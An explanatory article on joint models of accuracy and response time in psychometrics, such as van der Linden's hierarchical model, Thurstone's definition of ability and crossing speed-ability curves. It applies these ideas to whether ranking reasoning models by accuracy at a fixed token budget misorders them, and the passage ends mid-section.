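# Measuring accuracy and response time together, and whether ranking AI models by accuracy at a fixed compute budget misorders them

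## Why a score depends on how long the test taker works

A test score normally counts correct answers and leaves out the time they took. Suppose two students answer the same 20 questions. Ana gets 16 right in ten minutes, and Ben gets 17 right in forty. Ben has the higher score, 85% to 80%, but Ana gets nearly four times as many correct answers per minute.

Some of this is luck. With only 20 questions, chance alone moves such a score by eight or nine percentage points, which is more than the gap between them. But the puzzle would remain even if a much longer test confirmed the gap. In *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, the psychometrician Wim van der Linden (2009) asked a sharper version of the question, which is why we should call two people's performances equal if they get the same number right but one takes far less time. Older test theory avoided the problem by sorting tests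 into two ideal types. In a pure speed test, the questions are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, so only pace matters. In a pure power test, time is unlimited, so only correct answers matter. Van der Linden argues that neither exists in practice and that every real test is a mixture.

### Latent traits and item response theory

Nobody can observe mathematical ability directly. Psychometricians treat it as a latent trait, a quantity they infer from behaviour, in this case from right and wrong answers. Item response theory (IRT) is the family of models they use for the inference. "Item" is their word for a question. A common version gives the chance that a person answers an item correctly as

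P(correct) = Φ(a(θ − b))

This is the formula in van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, with the allowance for lucky guesses left out. The symbols are:

- θ (theta) is the person's ability, on a scale where the population has mean 0 and variance 1.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale.
- a is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty.
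- Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability: the share of a standard bell curve that lies below that number.

If an item has discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0.6, a person one standard deviation above average (θ = 1) has a(θ − b) = 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so their chance of answering correctly is Φ(0.6), or about 0.73. An average person (θ = 0) has a chance of Φ(−0.9), or about 0.18. If the item discriminated poorly, with a = 0.5, the two chances would be 0.58 and 0.38, and a right answer would tell us much less about the person's ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half for any value of a.

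In practice, researchers estimate a, b and θ from many people's answers to many items. Unlike a plain count, these estimates can place people who answered different questions on one scale. Ana and Ben answered the same questions, so the method changes little for them. If the 20 items were interchangeable, each with a = 1 and b = 0, the best estimates of ability would be 0.84 for Ana and 1.04 for Ben.

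The formula does not include response time. This does no harm if everyone works at the same pace, but Ana and Ben did not, and most people make more mistakes when they hurry. The model therefore estimates the ability each of them showed at their chosen pace, which van der Linden calls effective ability. (The hierarchical model later in the 2005 report adds speed as a second latent quantity.) Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, distinguish effective ability from target ability, which the test is meant to measure. A student's effective ability falls below their target ability if they are bored and do not try, or if they rush an untimed test. The rushing student's score looks the same as that of a weaker student who took care.

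One sitting cannot separate these cases. *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* (Mutak et al., 2024) points out that a test usually yields only one effective speed and one effective ability per person. Giving Ana the same questions again with forty minutes would not separate the cases either, because she would remember some of the questions.

### Reasoning models and test-time compute

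Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text in small units called tokens. A reasoning model produces working before it answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide, this working may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Developers who use OpenAI's API pay for these reasoning tokens as output but don't see them.

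Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a problem, excluding the computation used to train it. Researchers usually count it in tokens. It increases when the model reasons for longer, or when someone runs the model several times on one problem and combines the answers.

AI models can also do different amounts of work on the same test. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how well AI agents organise scattered information into hierarchies. On one family of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.2 points below OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol but used about a fifth as many tokens. On another, Sol scored 27.1 points higher and used about four times as many tokens as Sonnet, and it is much harder to argue that this comparison was unfair to Sonnet. Token counts are only an approximate measure of how long each model worked, because they come from the harness, the software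 that runs the model and records what it does, and are not fully comparable between harnesses.

Models are much easier to measure than students in one respect, because a researcher can run the same model on the same question with a different token budget without the earlier attempt affecting the new one. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) did this with two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It tested each problem at 32 budgets, from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. At 500 tokens, the models solved 28.2% and 24.8% of the problems, respectively. Accuracy rose by smaller and smaller amounts as the budget grew, peaked at 12,000 tokens, and then fell. A plot of accuracy against budget is called an accuracy–compute curve, and a single benchmark score is one point on it.

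### Four arrangements that people call a fixed budget

An obvious remedy is to compare every model's accuracy at the same budget, but "the same budget" can mean at least four things, each holding a different quantity constant.

An evaluator can cap the number of tokens a model produces per question, and output that reaches the cap is truncated. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer such a cap, which covers the reasoning and the visible answer together. A model that is still reasoning when it reaches the cap may return no answer, which an evaluator will usually mark as wrong. To avoid truncation, OpenAI suggests that developers new to its reasoning models reserve at least 25,000 tokens. Models can also use very different numbers of tokens under the same cap. With a cap of 25,000, one model may stop at 2,000 and another at 24,000. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that when an agent works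 through a series of tool calls, the cap applies to each request separately and does not limit the total.

With an **effort setting**, the evaluator asks for low, medium or high effort and the model decides how much reasoning to do on each question. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The levels aren't equivalent across models, even within one company. The same level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5, so comparing two models at high effort doesn't ensure that they do the same amount of reasoning. A higher setting also doesn't always improve accuracy. When *InfoOrgBench* raised the effort of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, token use rose by 12% and the mean score changed by −1.0 points. The 95% confidence interval was −3.0 to +0.7, so accuracy may not have changed at all.

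Most school exams set one time limit for the whole test, which brings in a skill the other arrangements leave out: deciding how to divide time among the questions. Tijmstra and Bolsinova illustrate this with three imaginary people who would perform identically at any given pace and who take a timed test of 20 equally hard questions. One paces herself and finishes. The other two work slowly and have used 90% of the time after nine questions. One of them then rushes through the remaining eleven, while the other answers one more carefully and leaves ten blank. Their scores will differ, although all three have the same level of the ability the test is meant to measure.

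In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with a point value for each problem and a single allowance of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the problems in the order given and spent heavily on the early ones. The correlation between a problem's position and the tokens it received was −0.17 in exams of five problems and −0.48 in exams of twenty. Point values made almost no difference to how the models spent their tokens. The five models that the researchers ran on their own machines did substantial work on 80% of the problems in the short exams but only 40% in the long ones. A score from such an exam partly measures how well a model rations its tokens, and it can depend on which problems come first.

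Companies charge different prices per token, and their models produce tokens at different rates. If one model costs $2 per million tokens and another costs $10, five cents buys 25,000 tokens from the first and 5,000 from the second. If one model writes 50 tokens a second and another writes 200, they produce 3,000 and 12,000 tokens in a minute. Two models that use the same number of tokens can therefore differ greatly in cost and time, so their ranking at equal tokens may not hold at equal dollars or equal seconds.

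Careful evaluators state which arrangement they used. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines accuracy only relative to a budget and other conditions, including the tasks, the information the model can see and the harness. Its basic budget is 131,072 tokens for a mathematics or programming problem and 393,216 for an agent's task, with further limits on wall-clock time and the number of calls. It states that these are maximums and that actual costs are not matched, so it reports tokens used and dollars spent alongside accuracy.

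### What a ranking is supposed to measure

A(m, c) is the accuracy of model m when it gets compute c, under one stated arrangement. A fixed-budget ranking picks a budget B and sorts the models by A(m, B). *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) concludes that a benchmark therefore has a family of orderings, one for each token budget. A change in order between budgets doesn't by itself make a ranking wrong. A ranking misorders two models if it puts X above Y when Y does better on some other quantity that the ranking was supposed to track. "Misordered" has no meaning until someone names that quantity, and there are four serious candidates for it.

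Ana and Ben's raw scores measure *accuracy at the chosen pace*, and by that measure Ben wins, 17 to 16. For a model, this is accuracy at whatever compute it uses by default, which suits a buyer who will never change the settings. But the vendor partly determines that pace. Anthropic set the default effort to high on Claude Opus 5 and to medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so comparing them at their defaults compares Anthropic's choice of settings as well as the models.

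*Accuracy at one common budget.* Van der Linden argues that scores reflect the order of people's abilities only when everyone works at the same speed. For a timed test, Tijmstra and Bolsinova would set that speed in advance, for example at the pace that gives a person a 90% chance of finishing. We don't know how Ana and Ben would rank if given equal time, because nobody saw Ben work for ten minutes or Ana for forty. A ranking of models by this measure has to state the token budget. Apart from sampling error, a ranking made at 16,000 tokens orders models correctly by their accuracy at 16,000 tokens, but it may well misorder them by their accuracy at 100,000.

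The oldest candidate is accuracy with unlimited time. In 1937 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which that person would have an even chance of success given infinite time. This definition works well if accuracy rises with time and then levels off, as Tijmstra and Bolsinova expect for people on untimed tests. It is harder to apply to models like the two that got worse after 12,000 tokens, because one has to choose between accuracy at the peak of the curve and accuracy at its far end.

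A score can include a penalty for time. If a correct answer is worth one point and each minute subtracts k points, Ana's result is worth 16 − 10k and Ben's 17 − 40k. They tie at k = 1/30, so Ana's result is better only for someone who would give up more than one correct answer to save half an hour. The same calculation works for models, with dollars or seconds in place of minutes, but the user has to choose the penalty because the test data don't determine it.

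## Van der Linden's model of ability and speed

To compare people at the same speed, we need a measure of speed, and response time alone isn't one. Van der Linden shows why in his 2009 paper with two addition problems, 375 + 229 and 375 + 229 + 58 + 79. If one student solves the short problem in 9 seconds and another solves the long one in 13, the second student took more time but may well have worked faster, because the long problem has more steps.

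He borrows his definition from physics, where speed is distance divided by time. On a test, the labour that a question requires takes the place of the distance:

speed = labour / time

If the long problem involves twice as much labour as the short one, the first student does 1/9 of a unit of labour per second and the second does 2/13, which is 38% faster. Nobody can observe labour directly, so the model treats it as an unknown property of each item and estimates it from many people's response times.

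Response times can't fall below zero but can be very long, so their distribution has a long right tail. Taking logarithms makes it more symmetric and turns the division into a subtraction. And since a person's time on an item is partly random, the equation describes an expected value:

E(ln T) = β − τ

T is the person's time on the item, τ (tau) is the person's speed, and β (beta) is the item's time intensity, which is the logarithm of the labour the item requires. Adding 0.69 to τ halves the typical time, and adding 0.69 to β doubles it.

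Time intensity differs from difficulty. The long addition problem takes more time than the short one but is hardly more difficult, because a student who can add three-digit numbers will have little trouble with two-digit ones.

The same paper prints the records of two college students who answered the same 15 questions on quantitative and scientific reasoning. One question took them 47 and 117 seconds, and another took them 5 and 9. The students worked independently, but their times had a correlation of about 0.9 across the 15 questions because some questions take everyone longer. Subtracting one student's log time from the other's on each question cancels β. The average difference is 0.64, so the quicker student worked about 1.9 times as fast (e^0.64). The quicker student got seven questions right, and the slower one got eight.

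### One equation for the answer and one for the time

The model that van der Linden published in 2007 starts with two equations for one person answering one item. For the answer, it uses the IRT formula from the previous section and puts back the allowance for guessing:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) Φ(a(θ − b))

Here c is the chance that someone with very low ability answers correctly. The other equation gives the time:

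ln T = β − τ + ε

The random term ε has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/α, where α (alpha) is the item's precision parameter, so T has a lognormal distribution. The larger α is, the more closely times cluster around the typical time. If α = 2, about two thirds of a person's times on such items lie within a factor of 1.65 of the typical time. If α = 4, the factor is 1.28, and a single response time gives a more precise estimate of how fast the person works.

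Speed does not appear in the equation for the answer, and ability does not appear in the equation for the time. Researchers can therefore use a different IRT model or time distribution without changing the other equation.

In *Statistical Tests of Conditional Independence Between Responses and/or Response Times*, van der Linden and Glas (2010) applied the model to 1,104 candidates and 96 questions from the Uniform CPA Exam, the US licensing exam for accountants. They replaced Φ with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−x), which has a similar S shape. Their average item had a = 0.597, b = 0.297, c = 0.142 and β = 4.06. (The paper prints b with a minus sign, but its figure of 0.533 for an average candidate's chance of success is correct only if b is positive.) The worked example here uses these values and assumes α = 2, because the paper gives no average for α.

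Take a candidate with ability θ = 1 and speed τ = 0.3.

- **Answer:** a(θ − b) = 0.597 × 0.703 = 0.42. The logistic function turns this into 0.603, and the chance of a correct answer is 0.142 + 0.858 × 0.603 = 0.66.
- **Time:** the expected log time is 4.06 − 0.3 = 3.76, and e^3.76 is about 43 seconds. This is the median. With α = 2, 95% of such times would fall between 16 and 114 seconds.

An average candidate, with θ = 0 and τ = 0, has a 0.53 chance of success and a median time of 58 seconds.

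### How people and items vary

The model's second level describes how people differ. It assumes that θ and τ follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, in the population. Its key parameter is ρ (rho), the correlation between speed and ability. If ρ is positive, more able people tend to work faster, and if ρ is negative, they tend to work more slowly.

Estimating the model requires fixing its scales first. Adding 1 to every person's τ and every item's β would leave all the predicted times unchanged, so both versions fit the data equally well. The scale of θ is already fixed, and van der Linden also sets the mean of τ to 0. He doesn't need to fix the variance of τ because log seconds already have a unit.

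ρ is the only thing in the model that connects a person's accuracy to their pace. Unless it is zero, response times carry some information about ability, and the model uses them to adjust each person's estimate. If ρ = 0.30, speed accounts for 9% of the variance in ability.

The item parameters a, b, c, α and β also have a joint distribution, a multivariate normal. The correlation between difficulty and time intensity matters most here, because it can make the raw times misleading. Van der Linden gives an example from the arithmetic test of the ASVAB, the aptitude test that the US armed forces give to recruits. The test is adaptive, meaning that a computer gives harder questions to people who are doing well. Speed and ability had almost no correlation, yet the more able test takers spent considerably more time on the test. They took longer because they got harder questions, which also tended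 to be more time-intensive (the correlation was 0.65).

Researchers estimate all the model's parameters together with a Bayesian method called Gibbs sampling. A computer draws a plausible value for each group of parameters given the current values of the others, and repeats this cycle thousands of times. In *A Multivariate Multilevel Approach to the Modeling of Accuracy and Speed*, Klein Entink, Fox and van der Linden (2009) fitted a version of the model to data from 388 college students. They ran 20,000 cycles and discarded the first 10,000 to give the values time to settle.

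### The models it replaced

Earlier psychometricians had tried to put accuracy and time into a single equation. In 1987 E. E. Roskam did it by adding log time to ability. In the form that van der Linden gives, the model is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + ln t − b)))

Roskam wanted to represent the speed–accuracy tradeoff, and in this equation more time always raises the chance of success. Suppose a person with θ = 0 faces an item with b = 2, and t is in minutes. The chance of success is 12% after one minute, 50% after 7.4 minutes and 89% after an hour. The equation implies that anyone can solve any item given enough time, which is hard to believe of a vocabulary question. It also has no parameter for the item's time intensity, so it treats the actual time on an item as if it were the person's speed.

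David Thissen's model of 1983 did the reverse and put ability into the equation for time:

ln T = μ + s + β − k(aθ − b) + ε

Here μ is an overall level, s is the person's slowness, β is the item's slowness, and k sets how strongly time depends on ability and difficulty. If k is positive, more able people answer faster and harder items take longer. With k = 0.3 and a = 1, a person one standard deviation more able than another with the same s takes 26% less time. This makes it unclear what s measures, because the person's pace depends on both s and θ.

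Van der Linden objected that both models mix up levels of analysis. The speed–accuracy tradeoff describes what happens when one person changes pace. But on an ordinary test, he argues, each person settles on a pace and more or less keeps to it. Their ability at that pace is then a single number, so an equation for their answers doesn't need a time term. Thissen's model has a different problem, because it takes an observation about a population, that more able people tend to be faster, and builds it into an equation about an individual.

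The correlation between ability and speed across people can change sign even when the tradeoff within each person stays the same. Suppose that Carla and Dan both lose half a unit of ability for every unit of speed they gain. Carla's ability at speed τ is 1 − 0.5τ, and Dan's is −1 − 0.5τ. If Carla works at τ = 0.4 and Dan at τ = −0.4, she shows an ability of 0.8 and he shows −0.8, so the faster person is abler. If they swap speeds, she shows 1.2 and he shows −1.2, so the slower person is abler. We therefore can't use an estimate of ρ to work out how much accuracy anybody would gain by slowing down. To learn that, as van der Linden points out, a researcher has to make the same person work at different speeds.

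He also argued on empirical grounds that if Roskam were right, IRT models that ignore time should never fit, yet testing organisations have used them successfully for decades. This is less convincing than the argument about levels, because an ordinary IRT model treats any effect of time as noise and can still fit tolerably well.

The assumption of a steady pace can be tested on the CPA exam, which presents its questions in random order, so a drift in pace can't come from the questions. Van der Linden reports that candidates were slower at the start by at most 1.3 seconds on average, on questions that typically took about a minute. This rules out a large drift shared by everyone, but individual changes in opposite directions could still cancel out in the average.

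### Estimates of ρ from human tests

By 2009, researchers had fitted the model to several tests, and van der Linden collected the results. The table also gives the correlation between item difficulty and time intensity.

| Test | Speed and ability (ρ) | Difficulty and time intensity |
|---|---|---|
| ASVAB arithmetic | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Uniform CPA Exam | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| GMAT quantitative (business school admission) | −0.25 | −0.33 |
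| Dutch as a foreign language | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Natural World Assessment Test | −0.65 | 0.21 |

The last row should give ρ = −0.76, not −0.65. Klein Entink and colleagues report −0.76 from the full data for the Natural World Assessment Test, the reasoning test that the two students with 15 questions took. The 0.21 also comes from their paper. With either value of ρ, this is by far the strongest correlation between speed and ability in the table.

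Harder items usually take longer, except on the GMAT, but ρ has no consistent sign. Van der Linden thinks the sign depends on the time limit, because more able people manage their time better. They speed up to finish when the limit is tight, which makes ρ positive, and slow down to use the extra time when there is plenty, which makes ρ negative.

This is plausible, but he devised it after seeing the estimates, and he doesn't compare them with any measure of how tight each time limit was. The Natural World data fit it in one respect, since Klein Entink and colleagues found no sign that students were running out of time. But the same data suggest that a good part of the negative correlation may come from students who rushed because they didn't care about the test. The university required its students to take it, and some cared more than others. Students who reported more effort had higher ability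 (a coefficient of 0.25) and lower speed (−0.22). SAT scores, from the US college admission test, predicted ability but not speed. If skilled time management were the main reason that abler students slowed down, students with high SAT scores should be slower too.

A value of ρ near zero also does not rule out a strong relationship, because a correlation only measures how well a straight line describes it. Liu and Wang (2023), in *What Can We Learn from a Semiparametric Factor Analysis of Item Responses*, reanalysed mathematics data from PISA 2015, an international survey of 15-year-olds. An earlier analysis with a bivariate normal distribution had put the correlation at −0.2 and concluded that speed and ability were only weakly related. Liu and Wang estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found that it was strong but curved.

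### Conditional independence

The model's most controversial assumption is that, once we know a person's ability and speed, the time they take on an item tells us nothing more about whether they got it right. In symbols, with u = 1 for a correct answer and u = 0 for a wrong one,

f(u, t | θ, τ) = f(u | θ) × f(t | τ)

The accountancy candidate in the worked example has a 0.66 chance of answering correctly, whether the answer takes 20 seconds or 100. The chance of answering correctly within the median time of 43 seconds is therefore 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.33.

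This assumption is compatible with the speed–accuracy tradeoff, which concerns the choice of τ. If the candidate decided to work more slowly throughout, τ would fall and θ would rise. The assumption applies once the candidate has chosen a speed, when the remaining variation in time is supposed to be random.

It also doesn't imply that times and answers are uncorrelated in the raw data. Many studies of real tests find that correct answers are faster than wrong ones, while laboratory experiments find that people get more right when they take longer. Van der Linden and Glas reconcile the two. If abler people tend to be faster, then in a mixed group the correct answers will come disproportionately from fast people, even though each of them would do better by slowing down. (The 2009 paper gets the sign of this effect the wrong way round.)

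Van der Linden and Glas then tested the assumption on the CPA data. For each item they added a parameter λ (lambda), which lets the expected log time differ between correct and wrong answers from people of the same speed:

E(ln T) = β − τ − λu

Conditional independence requires λ = 0. The test rejected this at the 5% significance level for 56 of the 96 items, compared with the roughly five rejections expected by chance alone.

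They replied that a large sample makes even trivial violations detectable. The estimates of λ were centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.008. A shift of that size changes the response time on an average item by 0.47 seconds, compared with an average response time of 75.39 seconds.

The two results are hard to reconcile. By the paper's formulas, if 600 people answer an item correctly and α = 2, the test rejects only when the estimate of λ is at least 0.04 in absolute value. That is five times the reported standard deviation, so either the response times varied far less than usual or the estimates are too small. Still, a λ of 0.04 is only about 2.3 seconds on an average item, so the violations could be several times larger than reported and remain modest.

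A small average effect may also hide larger ones that cancel out. *Conditional Dependence between Response Time and Accuracy* (Bolsinova, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2017) lists several reasons why time and accuracy might stay related, and their effects can run in opposite directions. A person who becomes more cautious partway through a test gets slower and more accurate, while a person who gets tired becomes slower and less accurate. A student who skipped the relevant chapter will find one question harder, and take longer on it, than its parameters predict. People may also use different methods, such as working out 1400 − 797 in their heads or in columns on paper, and these can differ in time and reliability. Fast random guesses are usually wrong, but on a question with very tempting wrong options, a weak student may do better by guessing than by thinking.

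Later models drop the assumption. Some allow a leftover correlation between time and accuracy on each item. Others sort responses into classes, such as fast and slow, with different accuracy in each. Still others let the chance of success depend on whether the answer was slow for that person and item. In the worked example, one could add 0.2z to a(θ − b), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the log time exceeds its expected value. An answer after 26 seconds (z = −1) would then have a 0.62 chance of being right, and one after 71 seconds (z = 1) would have a 0.70 chance. The original model gives 0.66 for both. The 0.2 is invented, and on real items the effect can be positive or negative.

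Bolsinova and colleagues point out that most of these models describe the dependence without explaining it. Because times and answers alone often can't distinguish caution from fatigue or guessing, they recommend adding other information, such as the type of school a student attends. Researchers have also relaxed the assumption that each person works at a steady pace. Mutak et al. describe a 2016 model by Fox and Marianti that lets each person's speed change during the test.

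But a model can fit poorly even when its basic structure is right. Liu and Wang kept conditional independence and replaced the model's other assumptions, such as lognormal times and a fixed S-shaped curve, with flexible ones. Their model fitted the PISA data reasonably well, so some of the apparent remaining link between time and accuracy may come from assuming curves of the wrong shape.

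## When accuracy scores put people in the wrong order

The hierarchical model estimates one speed and one ability for each person. Van der Linden treats that pair as a single point on a curve, θ(τ), which gives the ability the person would show at each speed they might have chosen. The curve falls as speed rises because people make more errors when they work faster. He makes speed the independent variable because people can partly control their pace but have to accept the success rate that comes with it. Their pace depends on how they understand the instructions, how tight the time limit seems and how they like to work. The test measures how well they do at that pace but not at any other.

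Strictly speaking, the curve is an upper limit, and someone who isn't trying can end up anywhere below it. The examples that follow assume that everyone is trying.

Van der Linden expects a more able person's curve to lie above a less able person's. The more able person gets more right at the same speed, or the same number right at a higher speed. A test score gives only accuracy, the height of each person's point on their curve, so it can put two people in the wrong order if they worked at different speeds. He sees this as a fairness issue when some versions of a test force people to work faster than other versions do.

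### Two people with parallel curves

The simplest falling curve is a straight line:

θ(τ) = h − gτ

Here h is the person's ability at average speed (τ = 0), and g is the ability they lose for each unit of speed they gain. Suppose Eva has h = 1.0, Finn has h = 0.8, and both have g = 0.5. Eva works at τ = 0.5 and Finn at τ = −0.5, so he takes about 2.7 times as long on the same question.

| | Ability at τ = −0.5 | Ability at τ = 0 | Ability at τ = 0.5 |
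|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 (her pace) |
| Finn | 1.05 (his pace) | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Eva's ability is 0.2 higher than Finn's whenever they work at the same speed. But on the test they work at different speeds, where her ability is 0.75 and his is 1.05, so Finn ranks first. On questions with discrimination 1 and difficulty 0, she would get about 77% right and he would get 85%. A longer test wouldn't help, because it would only estimate the same two abilities more precisely.

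When two people have the same slope, the score reverses their order if the faster person's extra speed reduces their ability by more than their lead at a common speed. For Eva and Finn, the reduction is 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 and the lead is 0.2.

The same calculation works for Ana, who got 16 questions right in ten minutes, and Ben, who got 17 right in forty. Their speeds differ by ln 4 = 1.39, and their estimated abilities, 0.84 and 1.04, differ by 0.20. If they have the same slope and g is greater than 0.20/1.39, or about 0.14, Ana is more able at any common speed.

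That threshold is well below the values researchers have used in simulations. Tijmstra and Bolsinova simulated timed tests with g = 3.3, based on experiments by Goldhammer and colleagues with simple tasks and strict time limits. They also tried 1.65, which they thought might be closer to ordinary ability tests, though they concede that any choice is partly arbitrary. Neither value can be right for Ben over such a wide range of speeds, because even with g = 1.65, working at Ana's pace would cut his ability to −1.25, and he would get about two questions right out of 20. But a tenth of that slope would still put Ana ahead, leaving aside the luck in a 20-question test.

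People given the same time limit still work at different speeds. Pohl and von Davier (2018), in a commentary on Tijmstra and Bolsinova's paper, report that in some of their data up to 70% of the people who answered every question finished some time before the limit. Those people worked faster than they had to, so if slowing down would have helped them, their scores understate what they could have done in the time available.

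### Curves that cross

Now suppose that speed costs Finn much more than it costs Eva. They keep the same h, but her slope is 0.2 and his is 0.8:

Eva: θ(τ) = 1.0 − 0.2τ

Finn: θ(τ) = 0.8 − 0.8τ

The lines cross at τ = −1/3, the speed of someone who takes 1.4 times as long as average. Finn is better at slower speeds, leading by 1.20 to 1.10 at τ = −0.5, and Eva is better at faster speeds, leading by 0.90 to 0.40 at τ = 0.5. Making them both work at the same speed gives a fair comparison only for that speed, because neither of them is abler at every speed.

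Tijmstra and Bolsinova draw three hypothetical curves of this kind, whose order changes with speed. They conclude that a description of the ability a test measures is incomplete if it leaves out how fast people were supposed to work. In their view, when the order of people changes, the test has begun to measure a somewhat different attribute.

Van der Linden proposes ranking people by where their curves meet a straight line through the origin. If the curves never cross, any upward-sloping line that meets them gives the same order. If they cross, the order can depend on the line's slope, which he doesn't say how to choose, and on where zero speed lies, which is only a convention. For example, adding 1 to everyone's speed and every item's time intensity moves the point where Eva's and Finn's lines cross to τ = 2/3. A line through the origin with slope 1 then ranks Eva first because it meets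 her curve farther out, but a line with slope 3 ranks Finn first.

Some evidence suggests that speed affects people differently. Mutak et al. estimated how individuals' ability changed with their speed during the PISA tests, and found that the relationship was not negative for everyone and varied between subjects and countries. They also summarise *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?* (Domingue et al., 2022), which analysed 29 data sets and found a negative relationship on some tests but not on others. On certain tasks, ability first rose with speed and then fell.

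These results don't refute van der Linden's falling curve, because the people in these studies mostly changed pace on their own. People become slower and less accurate when they lose concentration, and faster and more accurate as they get used to the questions. Concentration moves a person nearer to their ceiling or farther from it, and practice may raise the ceiling. Neither effect shows what would happen if the person decided to hurry. But the results do make it risky to assume that everyone has the same slope.

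### Thurstone's definition of ability

One way to avoid choosing a speed is to give people unlimited time. In *Ability, motivation, and speed*, Thurstone (1937) represented one person's performance as a surface, with task difficulty on one axis, time on another, and the chance of success as the height. This chance falls as tasks get harder and rises as the person gets more time. He measured ability as the difficulty at which a person has an even chance of success given infinite time. He also thought that motivation affects how fast people work but not the level they can reach. If he was right, a bored student with infinite time would do as well as an equally able keen one.

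Van der Linden admired the definition but criticised the surface. The surface treats the answer as random and the time as fixed, although both come from the same unpredictable process. Thurstone also doesn't make clear whether "time" means the time allowed or the time taken. Finally, the surface lets a person make up for any increase in difficulty by spending longer. If that were always true, Thurstone's definition would fail, because with infinite time the chance of success would be above one half at every difficulty.

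The definition therefore needs accuracy to level off as people slow down. Eva's and Finn's straight lines don't do this, since they rise without limit as speed falls, so they can only be approximations over a middle range of speeds. Much, Mutak and colleagues (2026), in *Disengage When Returns Diminish*, use a curve that does level off. In their model, a person working on a question gathers information according to

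I(t) = μ(1 − e^(−rt))

and finds the answer when I(t) reaches the amount the question requires. The most information the person can ever gather is μ, and r is how quickly they approach that limit. The paper links μ to power and r to speed, both in Thurstone's sense.

Suppose Gita has μ = 12 and r = 1, Hugo has μ = 15 and r = 0.3, and time is in minutes. A question that requires 10 units of information takes Gita 1.8 minutes and Hugo 3.7. A question that requires 13 units takes Hugo 6.7 minutes, and Gita never solves it. Thurstone would call Hugo more able. But if a test had only the easier kind of question and allowed three minutes for each, Gita would get every question right and Hugo would get none right.

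Removing the time limit may not be enough to measure ability as Thurstone defined it, because people give up. In the model of Much and colleagues, they do so when progress becomes too slow. One of their example test takers would find the answer after 8.1 units of time but gives up before 6. For untimed tests, Tijmstra and Bolsinova use a more practical version of Thurstone's definition, which is the ability a person shows at a speed where slowing down further wouldn't help. Measuring this still requires the person to keep working that long.

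Pohl and von Davier question whether a test should aim at an ideal speed. In everyday life, nobody tells people the best speed for a task, so the ability they show at a pace they choose themselves may better predict how they will do later. They offer this as a conjecture and give no data on later outcomes. If they are right, and the test is meant to predict later performance, putting Finn first in the original example was not a mistake.

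### Why ρ can't reveal a wrong order

The correlation between speed and ability across people, ρ, does not show whether a ranking can be trusted. A researcher is not justified in worrying about scores that ignore time just because ρ is far from zero, or in dismissing that worry because ρ is close to zero.

A nonzero ρ doesn't bias an estimate of effective ability. Under conditional independence, the chance of a correct answer depends on the person only through θ. With enough questions, Eva's answers will therefore give an estimate of 0.75, whether the fast people in her population tend to be strong or weak. Ignoring her response times when ρ isn't zero only makes the estimate somewhat less precise.

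Whether 0.75 puts her in the right place relative to Finn is a separate matter. Suppose that everyone has the same slope g, so the correct order at any common speed is the order of h. Since θ = h − gτ,

Cov(θ, τ) = Cov(h, τ) − g Var(τ)

Covariance has the same sign as correlation but isn't limited to values between −1 and 1. The term Cov(h, τ) describes which people choose to work fast, and g Var(τ) describes how much accuracy they lose by working faster. Testing each person at only one speed gives an estimate of the left-hand side, but many combinations of the terms on the right produce the same value.

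The two terms can cancel. Suppose g = 1, and two people who work at τ = −0.5 show abilities of 0.2 and 0.8, while two who work at τ = 0.5 show abilities of 0 and 1. Both pairs average 0.5, so ρ is zero. At average speed, the slow pair would drop to −0.3 and 0.3 and the fast pair would rise to 0.5 and 1.5, so the person with the lowest score is actually the second best of the four.

Accuracy scores put a quarter of all pairs of people in the wrong order when g = 2 and speed and effective ability are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 respectively.

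A strong correlation is no more informative. The table shows three students at each of two schools, working at three different speeds, again with g = 1.

| Speed τ | School 1: ability at average speed | School 1: ability shown | School 2: ability at average speed | School 2: ability shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

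In both schools, ρ = −1. At School 1, the more able students work more slowly, which exaggerates their lead but leaves everyone in the right order. At School 2, the more able students work faster, which lowers their scores by more than their greater ability raises them, so the scores put the students in exactly the reverse order.

Tijmstra and Bolsinova's simulation shows the same thing under less simplified conditions. They simulated 5,000 people taking a 40-question test with a 20-minute limit. Half worked at the intended speed and half worked more slowly, so some ran out of time. They then estimated each person's ability from the questions that person had reached and compared the estimates with the ability each person would have shown at the intended speed.

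The estimates had a correlation of 0.92 with that ability when ρ was 0.43, 0.83 when ρ was −0.47, and 0.76, the lowest, when ρ was −0.03. If the estimates were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.76 would mean that about 23% of pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 13% for a correlation of 0.92. Having only 40 questions causes some of these errors in every condition.

### What the joint model does with speed

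The hierarchical model uses response times to improve its estimates, not to correct for differences in pace. The resulting adjustment can go in the opposite direction from the one needed to compare people at a common speed.

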